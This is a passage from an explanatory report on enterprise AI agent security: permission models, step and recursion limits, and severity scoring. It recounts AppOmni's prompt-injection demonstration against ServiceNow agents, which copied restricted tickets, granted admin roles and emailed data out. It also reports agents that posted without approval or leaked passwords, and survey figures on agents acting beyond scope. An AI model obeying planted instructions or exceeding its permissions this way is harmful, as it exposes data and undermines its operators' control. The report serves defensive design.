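| Sign-in, all staff, records filtered by user at retrieval | 40 people |

Sign-in keeps strangers out but doesn't limit what employees can see. It is still essential, because an agent has to identify a user correctly to apply that user's permissions. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company AppOmni impersonated an administrator, and an agent running with the administrator's rights could create a new account with full access.

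A sharing limit reduces how many people can exploit an agent's broad credentials, but each of them can still reach everything those credentials open. In the example, 24 members of the IT team gain access to HR files they have no reason to read. Copilot Studio administrators can cap how many people a maker shares an agent with, and Microsoft enforces the cap when someone tries to share. In Agent Builder, a stricter policy affects only new sharing, so an agent already shared with everyone stays open until somebody changes its sharing settings.

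Filtering at retrieval suits an agent that searches a large store of documents through a single account. In guidance reported by Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend limiting each search to the user's permissions in the company's existing access system. Software then removes anything the user may not see before the results reach the model. This gives the same intersection, U ∩ A, but the account still has broad rights, so a faulty filter could expose everything the account can read. With delegated permission, the file server itself would refuse requests for files the user may not see.

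Both methods rely on the permissions in U being right, and sharing an agent can change them. When a maker shares an Agent Builder agent with named colleagues, the maker can also share the files the agent uses from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The agent still respects each person's permissions, but sharing the files widens them. Removing someone from the agent later does not remove their access to the files.

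*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that checking permissions only at the start of a long task is not enough, because someone may withdraw them while the agents are working. If an employee leaves the HR team at noon, an agent that checked their permissions at nine could keep opening HR files all afternoon.

### Exposures that happened

In March 2026, engineers at Meta could see sensitive company and user data they were not approved to view. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an employee had asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the employee's approval. The answer was wrong, and when another employee acted on it, the data became visible for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said no user data was mishandled.

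OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), whose summary is machine-written, attributes the exposure to a "rogue" agent. Meta disputes this, saying that the agent only answered a question and a person made the change. The two accounts are compatible on the main facts, since nobody had approved the post and the agent did not change any permissions itself.

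The employee who made the change in the Meta incident apparently had the right to make it, so this was not a confused-deputy failure. An AI safety executive quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* said that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Delegated permission would not have helped, but requiring a second person to approve changes to data access might have, as might a rule that the agent could draft forum posts but not publish them.

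*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports another case, in which a coding assistant could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that can include passwords, and leaked live passwords and access tokens for an HR system. A coding assistant usually runs with the rights of the person at the keyboard, so the intersection rule probably allowed all of this. When U contains production passwords, delegation protects very little, and the remedy is to keep the passwords somewhere the assistant can't read.

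It may be much harder to detect an employee reading restricted files through an agent that uses a colleague's credentials. The employee has only asked the agent a question, and the file server's log shows an authorised person opening a file. Microsoft says it repeatedly sees agents in real organisations that are shared too widely and have excessive privileges. This is good evidence that employees commonly have the opportunity to read files this way, but not that they often do so.

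### What researchers demonstrated

AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's system of AI agents, in 2025. By default, these agents run with the rights of whoever starts them (the delegated arrangement). AppOmni's researcher created an ordinary user who could submit support tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to process the ticket. The agent brought in a more powerful agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into one the ordinary user could read.

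ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, the researcher got agents to give a user an administrator's role and to email data out of the company. These were demonstrations on a system the researcher had set up, not attacks on a customer.

Under the access rule, delegation failed because the relevant U belonged to the administrator who started the run, not to the person who wrote the planted text. An administrator's permissions cover almost everything. Delegation stops a junior employee from borrowing the agent's rights, but the agent can still misuse a senior employee's rights when it reads something the junior employee wrote.

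ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AppOmni found this more alarming than a bug, because the risk came from default settings. Agents on the same channel could find and enlist one another unless someone separated them. AppOmni recommends grouping agents by task and requiring a person to approve powerful actions, such as changing records or sending email.

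Limits on what a user has authorised can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment system accepts the instruction because the finance agent has a valid credential and the system has no way to check what the user authorised.

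Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces to study failures of this kind. One tests whether agents that delegate to each other release more information than the requester is allowed to receive. It includes a list of permitted fields, which software can compare with what the requester received. Another has five customer-service agents, each with its own compensation limit. If each agent may pay £50 and the company's cap is £100 per customer, three permitted £50 payments to one customer would exceed the cap.

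Failures recurred across the kinds of rule the researchers tested. As the compensation example shows, the union and intersection rule treats each permission separately, so it misses limits on using permissions together. Ma and colleagues also had software agents diagnose the failures and repair the workflows. One possible repair is to carry the requester's permissions through every handover, so that the finance agent in the invoice example could only read.

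### What organisations report about agent permissions

Help Net Security reported on an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Three in four had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have, and similar shares reported unapproved connections and unapproved actions.

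Most respondents (84%) said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When respondents chose their two main controls for AI, about a quarter picked defining what an agent may do, making it the least popular choice. Each respondent could name only two controls, so the other three quarters may still set permissions. Illumio sells security software that limits what systems can reach, so the result suits its business.

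A survey of 202 IT and security leaders found a similar gap. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, while 33% had done the work to ensure it. Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence, which sells software that checks agents' authorisation. 65% of respondents reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, but more than half of those organisations caught the problem before it did damage (Global Security Mag, *New Cequence & EMA Research*). Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation at the moment it tried to act.

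Clutch, a directory of business-service firms, surveyed more than 1,100 full-time workers in September 2026. Tilo (2026), in *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds*, reports that 64% said they had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those said they had succeeded. Of the agents they built, 49% had access to employee or HR data. If that share applies to everyone who succeeded, about 30% of all respondents had built such an agent. Some of them probably work in HR and are the only users of their agent, so this figure measures access rather than over-exposure.

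Nearly half of these employees also said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, yet 74% said they knew exactly what data their agents could reach. Both may be true, since someone can know that an agent can access a customer list and still not expect it to email the list.

Maker authentication also makes it harder to tell who did what. The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells identity controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

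Except for Clutch, the companies behind these surveys sell products that address the problem they measured. The surveys agree with each other, so loose permissions are probably common, but the surveys count organisations or workers, not agents. They also can't show how often a particular setting leads to a leak.

### Is broad access the point of an internal agent?

A company might object that a help-desk agent is meant to serve everyone. If only the IT team can use it, a warehouse worker still has to phone someone to ask about parental leave. Restricting who can use an agent can remove most of its value, and a scanner that flags every widely shared agent will flag many of the most useful ones.

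The objection justifies broad sharing but not maker authentication. In Agent Builder, a maker can share an agent with the whole organisation, and the agent leaves out the contents of any document the user can't access. All 5,000 employees could use the help-desk agent this way, and only the 40 who can already read the HR folder would see its contents. A posture check should therefore treat broad sharing as far more serious when the agent also uses its maker's credentials.

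*AC4A* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, acknowledges that such a system can keep an agent within its permissions but can't ensure that the agent takes the right action. If an HR manager has the right to delete records, an agent using the manager's permissions may still delete the wrong one.

Some useful services also need more access than their users have. An employee should be able to ask how much leave they have left, but may not be allowed to open the spreadsheet that contains everyone's balances. An agent limited to the employee's permissions couldn't answer, and one using the technician's credentials would expose the whole spreadsheet. A better design is a tool that takes the employee's identity from the sign-in and returns only that person's row. The tool can read the whole spreadsheet, but neither the employee nor the model can change whose balance it looks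 up.

Agents that run on a schedule have no user whose permissions they can use. Microsoft warns that when an administrator bans maker-provided credentials, agents that run in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in. Such an agent needs its own account, and anyone who can direct the agent can then do whatever that account allows. For example, an agent that counts unresolved support tickets every night needs to read the tickets, but its account should have no access to the HR folder.

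## What do step and recursion limits prevent?

Step and recursion limits prevent a run from continuing indefinitely, which caps its cost and the number of actions it can take. They don't check whether an action is harmful. They matter most when nobody is monitoring the run. If the agent that counts support tickets every night keeps hitting an error and retrying, a limit may be the only thing that stops it before staff arrive in the morning.

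### A counter in the loop

In its simplest form, a step limit adds a counter to the agent loop:

```
steps = 0
history = instructions + user_message

while steps < MAX_STEPS:
    output = call_model(history)
    steps = steps + 1
    if output has no tool calls:
        return output
    results = run_tools(output)
    history = history + output + results

return "Stopped: step limit reached"
```

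The counter sits in ordinary software, so nothing the model writes can change it.

In this version, if the last permitted model call requests a tool, the tool runs but the loop ends before the model receives the result. The agent could send an email in its final step without reporting it to the user. A designer can avoid this by reserving one last model call, with no tools available, for a summary of what the agent did.

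A step limit is one of several caps, and each leaves something uncounted:

| Cap | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model calls, or rounds of model and tool work | One step can include many tool calls, and a tool that hangs never uses up a step |
| Tool calls | Each use of a tool | The model can still produce long, expensive text |
| Delegation depth | Levels of agents below the first | Each agent can start any number of others on the next level |
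| Time | Seconds or minutes since the start | A fast agent can spend a lot, or do a lot of damage, within the time |
| Money | The price of model use so far | Harmful actions can be cheap |

Developers can combine these caps. Waxell's *Recursion Bound Policy*, documentation from a company that sells controls for agents, lists separate default limits of 8 reasoning steps, 25 tool calls, 3 levels of delegation and 50 user messages. Some frameworks also limit requests per minute, which slows a loop without ending it.

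### What the main frameworks count

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph of connected parts. Its "recursion limit" is a step limit that caps the number of "super-steps", or rounds in which the graph runs one or more of its parts. LangChain gives a default of 25 for the JavaScript version.

According to a reply in the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, each model call uses one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many tools run in parallel. In that thread, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that stayed under a limit of 50. By the reply's count, the run used only about 33 to 35 super-steps. Some add-ons that run before or after each model call also use super-steps. By the reply's formula, an agent with no such add-ons can make 12 model calls under the default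 limit of 25, but only eight with one add-on before each model call.

The default in the Python version is less clear. LangChain's Python reference gives LangGraph's default limit as 25. But *When a loop will not stop*, a krishnaik.in lesson on version 1.2, describes the default as high enough that a sensible program never reaches it, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 25. A developer who needs a particular limit should set it explicitly.

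LangChain also offers Deep Agents, a ready-made agent for longer tasks built on LangGraph. An answer in *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?* cites the Deep Agents source code and gives a limit of 10,000.

OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a cap on turns. A turn is one model call plus any tool calls it requests. If one agent hands the conversation to another, the same loop continues with the new agent. The guide gives no default for the cap, but Tessl, which hosts a copy of the documentation for a 2025 version, lists a default of 10.

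Anthropic's agent toolkit also counts turns, including the final reply, but has no default limit. A run without a turn or spending cap continues until the model finishes on its own. Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a default of 500 model calls per run for its Agent Development Kit (ADK). The *Agents* documentation for CrewAI, a multi-agent framework, lists a default of 20 iterations. A third-party *Agent API reference* lists 25 for the same setting, so third-party documentation isn't a reliable guide to the default in an installed version.

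| Framework | What it counts | Default cap | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, JavaScript version | Super-steps | 25 | Error |
| Deep Agents | Super-steps | 10,000 | Error |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Turns | 10 | Error, or an answer the developer prepared |
| CrewAI | Iterations | 20 | The agent must give its best answer |
| Google ADK | Model calls | 500 | No further model calls |
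| Anthropic's agent toolkit | Turns | None | Error, with no final response |

Trustabl's scanner doesn't check for a missing cap in projects built with CrewAI or with OpenAI's or Anthropic's toolkits. This matters less for CrewAI and OpenAI's toolkit, which set a cap by default, but a project built with Anthropic's could pass the scan and have no limit at all.

### Errors, partial answers and handovers

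An error makes it obvious that the task is unfinished, but it can lose the agent's work. When LangGraph raises its error, the software that started the run doesn't automatically receive the agent's progress. The forum reply to nirgi lists several remedies, including saving the agent's state after every super-step and resuming from there with a higher limit, or adding a separate cap on model calls that ends the run normally. An older LangChain guide, *How to return state before hitting recursion limit*, describes an agent that tracks how many steps remain and returns what it has before they run out.

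CrewAI's approach gives the user an answer, but the agent's best attempt after 20 iterations may look just like a finished answer. For example, an employee who asks the help-desk agent for the total leave taken by a department could receive a figure based on half the files. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers write the reply themselves. In its guide's example, the agent tells the user that it couldn't finish and asks for a narrower request.

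A developer who wants a person to take over has to build the handover. It should list the actions the agent has already taken, because stopping a run doesn't undo them. If an agent is stopped after sending 20 of 40 emails, the job is left half done. According to the lesson on krishnaik.in, LangGraph abandons the run and leaves nothing half done, but that may be true of the lesson's example because it only adds to a number in memory.

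### What a loop costs

Long runs are expensive because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Suppose each step adds t tokens to the history. The first call sends t tokens, the second sends 2t and the nth sends nt. The total input over n steps is:

t + 2t + … + nt = t · n(n + 1) / 2

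The table uses t = 2,000 and an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens.

| Steps | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.33 |
| 25 | 650,000 | $1.95 |
| 500 | 250.5 million | $751.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 billion | $3,003 |

A 1,000-step run has 40 times as many steps as a 25-step run but uses 1,540 times as many tokens. A modest increase in the step limit can therefore greatly raise the worst-case bill.

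Many providers offer caching, which lowers the price of text the model has recently processed but not the number of tokens. In the 25-step run, 50,000 of the 650,000 tokens are new and the other 600,000 are repeats. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, the run would cost as much as 110,000 tokens at the normal price. In long runs, the cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

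Condensing the history reduces the token count. Deep Agents summarises older messages once the history reaches 170,000 tokens, which would take 85 steps at 2,000 tokens per step. 1,000 model calls would then use at most about 170 million tokens instead of a billion. But each further call still costs as much as processing a long document, so a condensed loop can become expensive if nothing stops it.

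### Agents that start other agents

Delegation can multiply work much faster than a loop in a single agent. Suppose the first agent starts three others, and each of those starts three more. Four levels below the first, the total is:

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents

With eight levels below the first, the total is 9,841 agents. A limit of 25 steps per agent does not cap the group's combined steps. The smaller tree, with 121 agents, could still take 3,025 steps, and the larger one 246,025.

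A depth limit caps the number of levels of agents, but not how many agents each one can start. Waxell's default limit of three blocks agents at the third level below the first agent, so only two levels below it can work. That allows 13 agents in total, including the first, if each starts three others, and 10,101 if each starts 100.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a depth limit on a platform for building apps without code. The limit counts how many times in a row one workflow schedules another, so a limit of 10 would still let one workflow start 1,000 others.

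Only a shared budget caps what the whole tree of agents can use. Software outside the agents tracks a single allowance of steps, tokens or money, and all the agents draw on it. Each agent has to reserve part of the allowance before it makes a call. Otherwise, 81 agents could check the balance at the same moment, each find enough for one more call, and together make 81 calls when the budget covers only one.

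LangGraph may provide something close to this for steps. In *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*, a forum member replying to valtahomes describes the recursion limit as a global cap covering the parent agent and the agents below it. A forum reply isn't a guarantee, so developers who rely on this should test it with a small limit and several agents. Under a shared limit, though, one runaway agent can use up the steps and stop the others before they finish.

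CrewAI avoids most of the problem because its agents can't delegate unless the developer allows it. The help-desk agent has no reason to start other agents, so turning delegation off is simpler than choosing a depth limit.

### Why agents fail to stop

A cap reliably stops loops caused by programming mistakes. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that the error raised at the limit is often due to an infinite loop, and gives an example in which two parts of a graph each pass control to the other with no exit. No model could end that loop, because the developer didn't include an option to stop.

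Other loops come from the model's own decisions, as when a coding agent tries a fix, sees the test fail and tries again with a slight variation. Madatha argues that coding tools lack a hard cap on self-correction attempts, and cites a 2025 study in which language models became much less effective at debugging within two or three attempts. If that held for current agents, an agent that used a 25-step allowance on one bug would waste most of it. But agents have improved a great deal since, and a failed attempt can give the agent information it needs. The finding is stronger evidence for asking an agent to change its approach after several failures than for setting a low cap on the whole run.

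Neither LangChain nor Madatha measures how often deployed agents get stuck. The main argument for a cap is that a well-chosen limit has almost no effect on ordinary tasks and holds an otherwise unbounded loss to a maximum that a company can calculate in advance.

An attacker could also try to keep an agent busy. Waxell presents its policy as a defence against "unbounded consumption", a category in the list of language-model risks from OWASP, which publishes software security guidance. A cap per run limits the victim's cost for each run, but not how many runs an attacker can start. If one employee could start 1,000 runs of the help-desk agent in a night, a 25-step cap would still allow 25,000 steps, so the agent also needs a limit per user or per day.

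### Caps that are present but don't work

A limit can be set and still have no effect. In Google's ADK, setting the limit on model calls to zero or below allows unlimited calls. A posture check that tests only whether the setting exists would pass an agent whose developer had switched the limit off.

Waxell's policy depends on other software to keep the counts. If the system running the agent never updates the number of tool calls, the policy treats it as zero every time and never blocks anything. A developer can also set the policy to warn instead of block, or disable one of the four limits by leaving it out. Scanning the policy file would reveal either of these settings, but not a count that is never updated. The quickest way to find that problem is to give the agent an endless task with a low limit and see whether it stops.

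The live system may also use a different limit from the one in the code. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked on a local computer, but the deployed agent still failed at 25. The deployed limit was stricter in this case, but a looser one would be more dangerous. A scanner that read only the code would miss both kinds of mismatch.

Restarting a run can reset its step counter. If a scheduling program treats the step-limit error as a temporary fault and retries twice, a cap of 25 steps allows 75 in total. Waiting for human approval can cause a similar problem. In a second guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the wait as a pause in the same run, partly to keep the turn count consistent.

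Some frameworks have more than one loop. CrewAI lets an agent plan before it starts work and has a separate setting to limit planning attempts. Planning is off by default, but if a developer turns it on without setting that limit, the agent keeps planning until it decides it is ready. The cap of 20 iterations applies only to the task, so an assessor should check both settings.

### One step can be enough

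Even the lowest useful step limit allows one action, which can be enough to cause serious harm, as at PocketOS. A low limit helps more when harm builds up gradually, such as when an agent sends a wrong email to one customer after another.

A step limit can still allow many actions, because one step can include several tool calls. In nirgi's run, the agent made an average of 3.5 tool calls for every model call. Under LangGraph's rules, an agent that requested 60 deletions in parallel would use only one super-step. A company worried about repeated actions should limit those actions directly, for example to five outgoing emails per run. For an action that can't be undone, requiring approval or narrowing the agent's credentials would give more protection than any limit on the count.

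### Limits for agents that work for hours

A low limit can also stop an agent that is working properly. LangChain acknowledges that complex graphs may reach the default limit without any fault, and shows developers how to raise it to 1,000. The lesson on krishnaik.in, however, says that raising the limit is almost never the fix, because the error means the loop can't make progress. That advice suits the lesson's example, which has no exit, but it is too strong for agents that now routinely work for hours.

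If each step takes 30 seconds, a ten-hour task needs 1,200 steps. A cap of 25 would end it after about 12 minutes, and a cap of 1,000 would end it after more than eight hours, when the company had paid for most of the work. Platforms have responded by raising their limits. Cloudflare's *Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance* (2026) announced that its service for running long multi-step programs, including but not limited to AI agents, now allows paying customers 10,000 steps by default instead of 1,024. One stated reason was to spare developers from splitting long jobs into chains of smaller workflows. This also helps safety, because one long run is easier to limit than a chain of runs with separate counters.

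A cap high enough for an overnight job, however, offers little protection to an agent that normally finishes in five steps. One solution is to set a separate limit for each task. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create*, the documentation for a tool that manages coding agents, describes a turn budget calculated from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. Complex tasks get more turns, and a developer who knows a job well can choose the number instead. The calculation can still be wrong, since a task that looks simple may turn out to be hard.

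Another solution is to check whether the agent is making progress. The lesson on krishnaik.in suggests printing the agent's state at the start of each round, because a state that never changes reveals the bug. Software could automate this check by stopping an agent that makes the same tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result three times. This would catch a stuck agent long before step 1,000. However, it would also stop an agent that is correctly checking every minute whether a file has arrived, and it would miss a stuck agent that rewords its request slightly each time.

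Spending caps track money, which is what a company most wants to limit, and they work whether steps are short or long. Anthropic's toolkit has a spending cap, but the software checks it only between turns. In *Why --max-budget-usd Is Not a Hard Cap*, Ozmen set a cap of $0.05 in Anthropic's coding tool and asked for a 5,000-word essay. The model finished the essay at a cost of $0.152, about three times the cap. This was one small test and the overshoot was only ten cents, but spending can exceed any cap checked between turns by the cost of a whole turn, or by one turn for each agent if many are working at once.

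Time limits can have the same weakness. The forum reply to nirgi gives an example of a 30-second deadline that the software checks before each model call, so a tool that hangs for an hour would delay the check by an hour. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers set a separate timeout on individual tools, which covers that case.

The reply to nirgi recommends both a budget for model and tool calls and a recursion limit. The budget is based on what the product needs, and the run ends normally when it runs out. The recursion limit is five to ten times higher than the longest expected run and catches a bug that the budget misses. Suppose almost all of the help-desk agent's questions take six model calls or fewer. The technician could set the budget at 12, which would use at most 156,000 input tokens if each step adds 2,000 to the input. The agent could then pass unfinished questions to the IT team with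 a list of what it did. If many of those questions turn out to be legitimate, the budget is too low.

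## How is severity assigned, and does it track harm?

Companies assign severity to agent findings by judgement, guided by written definitions or a formula. No one appears to have published a test of whether findings with higher severity labels lead to more harm. The labels still matter because a security team with 300 findings and time to fix 30 will mostly fix those rated most severe.

### Likelihood without importance

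AWS labels each check in Security Hub CSPM using two estimates. The first is how difficult it would be for an attacker to use the weakness. The second is how likely the weakness is to lead to a compromise, meaning damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a customer's data or systems. A grid converts the estimates into a label:

| | Compromise highly likely | Likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |
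|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy to exploit | Critical | Critical | High | Medium |
| Somewhat easy | Critical | High | Medium | Medium |
| Somewhat difficult | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Very difficult | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

For example, a company might fail to replace its users' access keys every 90 days, or it might keep an access key for the root user, the most powerful account. Both kinds of key are equally hard to steal, but a thief can do far more with the root key, so keeping one is more likely to lead to a compromise and gets a higher severity label.

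AWS assigns severity to each check, so every failure of the same check gets the same label. A code interpreter on a public network is rated high whether it handles salary records or test data, because the rating doesn't account for how important the affected resource is. Customers can record that importance in a separate field, and AWS advises them to consider it when they decide what to fix.

AWS's second method, described in *Determining the severity level of an exposure finding*, comes closer to measuring harm. It covers findings that can combine several weaknesses on one resource. Likelihood sets a starting label, then high impact raises it one level and low impact lowers it one. The scanner estimates impact from the resource's permissions and what else an attacker could reach with them. An exposure that starts at high would become critical if it led to many other systems, and medium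 if it led to few or none. If the scanner can't determine the impact, it uses likelihood alone.

### Worst outcomes and confidence values

Palo Alto Networks defines its severity labels mainly by the worst outcome of exploiting the fault. A critical risk could lead to a catastrophe, such as a large-scale data breach, and a high risk could lead to a significant breach. A medium risk weakens an agent's security but isn't an emergency, and a low risk is an operational problem that poses no security threat.

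These definitions don't account for how likely an attack is. A fault that almost nobody could exploit gets the same label as one that anybody could, if both could lead to the same breach. The labels also separate the risks poorly, since seven of the 13 are high. Significant gaps in monitoring count as high, so an agent that ignores its users' permissions gets the same label as a scanner whose credentials have expired.

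Trustabl calculates a number for each rule in its code scanner:

risk score = severity weight × confidence × 100

The severity weight is 0.15 for low, 0.40 for medium and 0.70 for high. The confidence value appears to reflect how reliably the rule detects a real fault, not how likely an attack is. A missing input guardrail on an agent with an MCP server scores 0.70 × 0.90 × 100 = 63. A missing iteration limit scores 28 in Google's ADK and 9 in LangChain.

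Multiplying by confidence can make a rule score below one of lower severity. A high-severity rule with a confidence of 0.50 would score 35, while a medium-severity rule with a confidence of 0.90 would score 36. None of Trustabl's 32 rules for OpenAI's toolkit has a confidence low enough for this to happen, so confidence only changes the order of those rules within each severity level.

The severity levels matter more, and some are hard to defend. In OpenAI's toolkit, a network call without a timeout scores 59.5, the same as an agent that searches the web without an input guardrail. The missing timeout might leave a task hanging, while the missing guardrail could let a stranger direct the agent through a web page.

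### AIVSS: a formula for agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the severity of a technical flaw and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Version 0.8, apparently still the latest, is dated March 19, 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

The starting figure comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used severity scale for software flaws. An assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and how badly exploiting it would affect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula converts the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical. AIVSS uses the same four bands.

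OWASP requires version 4.0 of CVSS, which separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to other systems. That separation suits agents, because a compromised agent can spread damage through its tools and to other agents.

The assessor then rates the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table applies them to the help-desk agent, assuming that it keeps partial logs and remembers only the current session:

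| Factor | What earns a full point | Help-desk agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting on live or critical systems without approval | 0.5: it acts alone, but only to answer questions and do sums |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 1.0: its interpreter runs any code, with open internet access |
| Language | Ordinary-language prompts that directly drive its tools | 1.0 |
| Context | Decisions driven by broad signals from its surroundings | 0.5: it uses a limited set of files |
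| Non-determinism | Widely varying behaviour with weak safeguards | 1.0: it has no input guardrail |
| Opacity | Actions that nobody can trace to a reason | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | Taking on different roles as it runs | 0.0: it always uses the technician's credentials |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Altering its own tools, or generating and running code | 1.0 |
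| **Factor sum** | | **6.0** |

Two formulas produce the final score. AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the amount added for the agent's abilities:

```
AARS  = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier
score = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, reasoning that attackers can quickly turn a demonstration against an agent into a real attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

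Suppose the component that fetches the help-desk agent's documents has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0, and a demonstration exists:

1. The gap between the CVSS score and the maximum is 10 − 6.0 = 4.0.
2. AARS is 4.0 × 0.60 × 0.97 = 2.328.
3. CVSS plus AARS is 8.328.
4. Without mitigation, the final score is 8.3, which is high.
5. With strong mitigation, it is 8.328 × 0.67, or 5.6, which is medium.

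### One judgement can decide the label

CVSS plus AARS can't exceed 10, because AARS is the gap between the CVSS score and 10 multiplied by terms that are never greater than 1. Strong mitigation lowers that maximum to 6.7, and the high band starts at 7.0. If an assessor judges the mitigation to be strong, the finding is therefore rated medium or below, even if the flaw has the maximum CVSS score and attackers are already using it. Partial mitigation lowers the maximum to 8.3, so the finding can't be rated critical.

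OWASP rates mitigation as strong only if it has been validated and can be enforced consistently under real conditions. But partial mitigation includes protection that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. An untested guardrail could therefore lower the help-desk agent's finding from 8.3 (high) to 6.9 (medium), even though some guardrails miss almost every planted instruction.

Removing a dangerous ability can affect the severity score less than this judgement does. If the technician removed the code interpreter, the agent's scores for tools and self-modification would both fall from 1 to 0, giving a factor sum of 4.0. With the same CVSS score, the result would be 7.6, which is still high.

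The identity factor can raise an agent's severity score after a repair. An agent that always uses its maker's credentials has a fixed identity and scores 0. Under delegated permission it takes on a different identity for each user, which would probably score at least 0.5. Switching to delegated permission would then raise the final score from 8.3 to 8.5, even though the change stopped warehouse workers from opening HR files. A careful assessor might lower the CVSS score to reflect the agent's narrower reach, but the identity factor itself does not lower the score for the repair.

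OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that its contributors agreed on while designing the system, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It set the minimum above zero because no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent.

The formula also pushes scores upwards. For an unmitigated flaw in the help-desk agent, with a factor sum of 6.0 and a multiplier of 0.97, it simplifies to:

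score = 0.418 × CVSS + 5.82

Even the mildest flaw would then be rated medium, and anything with a CVSS score of 2.8 or more would be high. OWASP's ten worked examples are similarly bunched, with CVSS scores that cover all four bands but adjusted ratings of critical for seven and high for three. Such labels would give a team little help in deciding which flaws can wait.

In OWASP's own examples, the adjustment barely changes the order of findings, although OWASP says the effect can be large. Apart from ties, the only change is that cascading failures and identity impersonation swap places.

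### Why the scores should not be averaged

OWASP warns assessors not to average scores across findings. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. Moving from 5.0 to 6.0 may represent a very different increase in harm than moving from 9.0 to 10.0, so a company's "average agent risk" of 6.3 would have no clear meaning. OWASP also advises treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical.

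That warning applies to part of the formula too. Dividing the factor sum by 10 gives the average of ten ordinal ratings, so it treats long-term memory and the power to run code as equally dangerous. Small differences in these ratings can change the label. In an example from Spektion, a security vendor, a CVSS score of 6.0, a factor sum of 7.0 and partial mitigation give a score of 7.2, which is high. The help-desk agent's factor sum is one point lower, and with partial mitigation it scores 6.9, which is medium. Two assessors who differed by half a point on each of two factors would assign different labels.

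In December 2025, OWASP surveyed the project's contributors, who ranked access control violations as the most severe of its ten agent risks. They also ranked manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions near the top, yet its worked example has the lowest score of the ten, at 7.1. Each example covers a single scenario, so this mismatch doesn't prove either ranking wrong. OWASP describes the survey as external validation, but it collected contributors' opinions and did not compare scores with actual harm.

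### Different labels for similar faults

The table compares labels for faults that at least one of the three scanners covers:

| Fault | AWS | Palo Alto Networks | Trustabl |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication or authorisation | High for a gateway | Critical for an agent | No label |
| Poorly isolated code or tools | High for an interpreter outside a private network | No label | High if AutoGen runs code on the host; medium for some unsandboxed tools in OpenAI's toolkit |
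| Missing records | Medium for a browser without session recording | High for an agent that can change data without an audit log | No label |
| No delegated permission | No label | High | No label |
| No input guardrail | No label | No label | High for agents with certain risky tools |
| No step limit | No label | No label | Medium in Google's ADK, low in LangChain |

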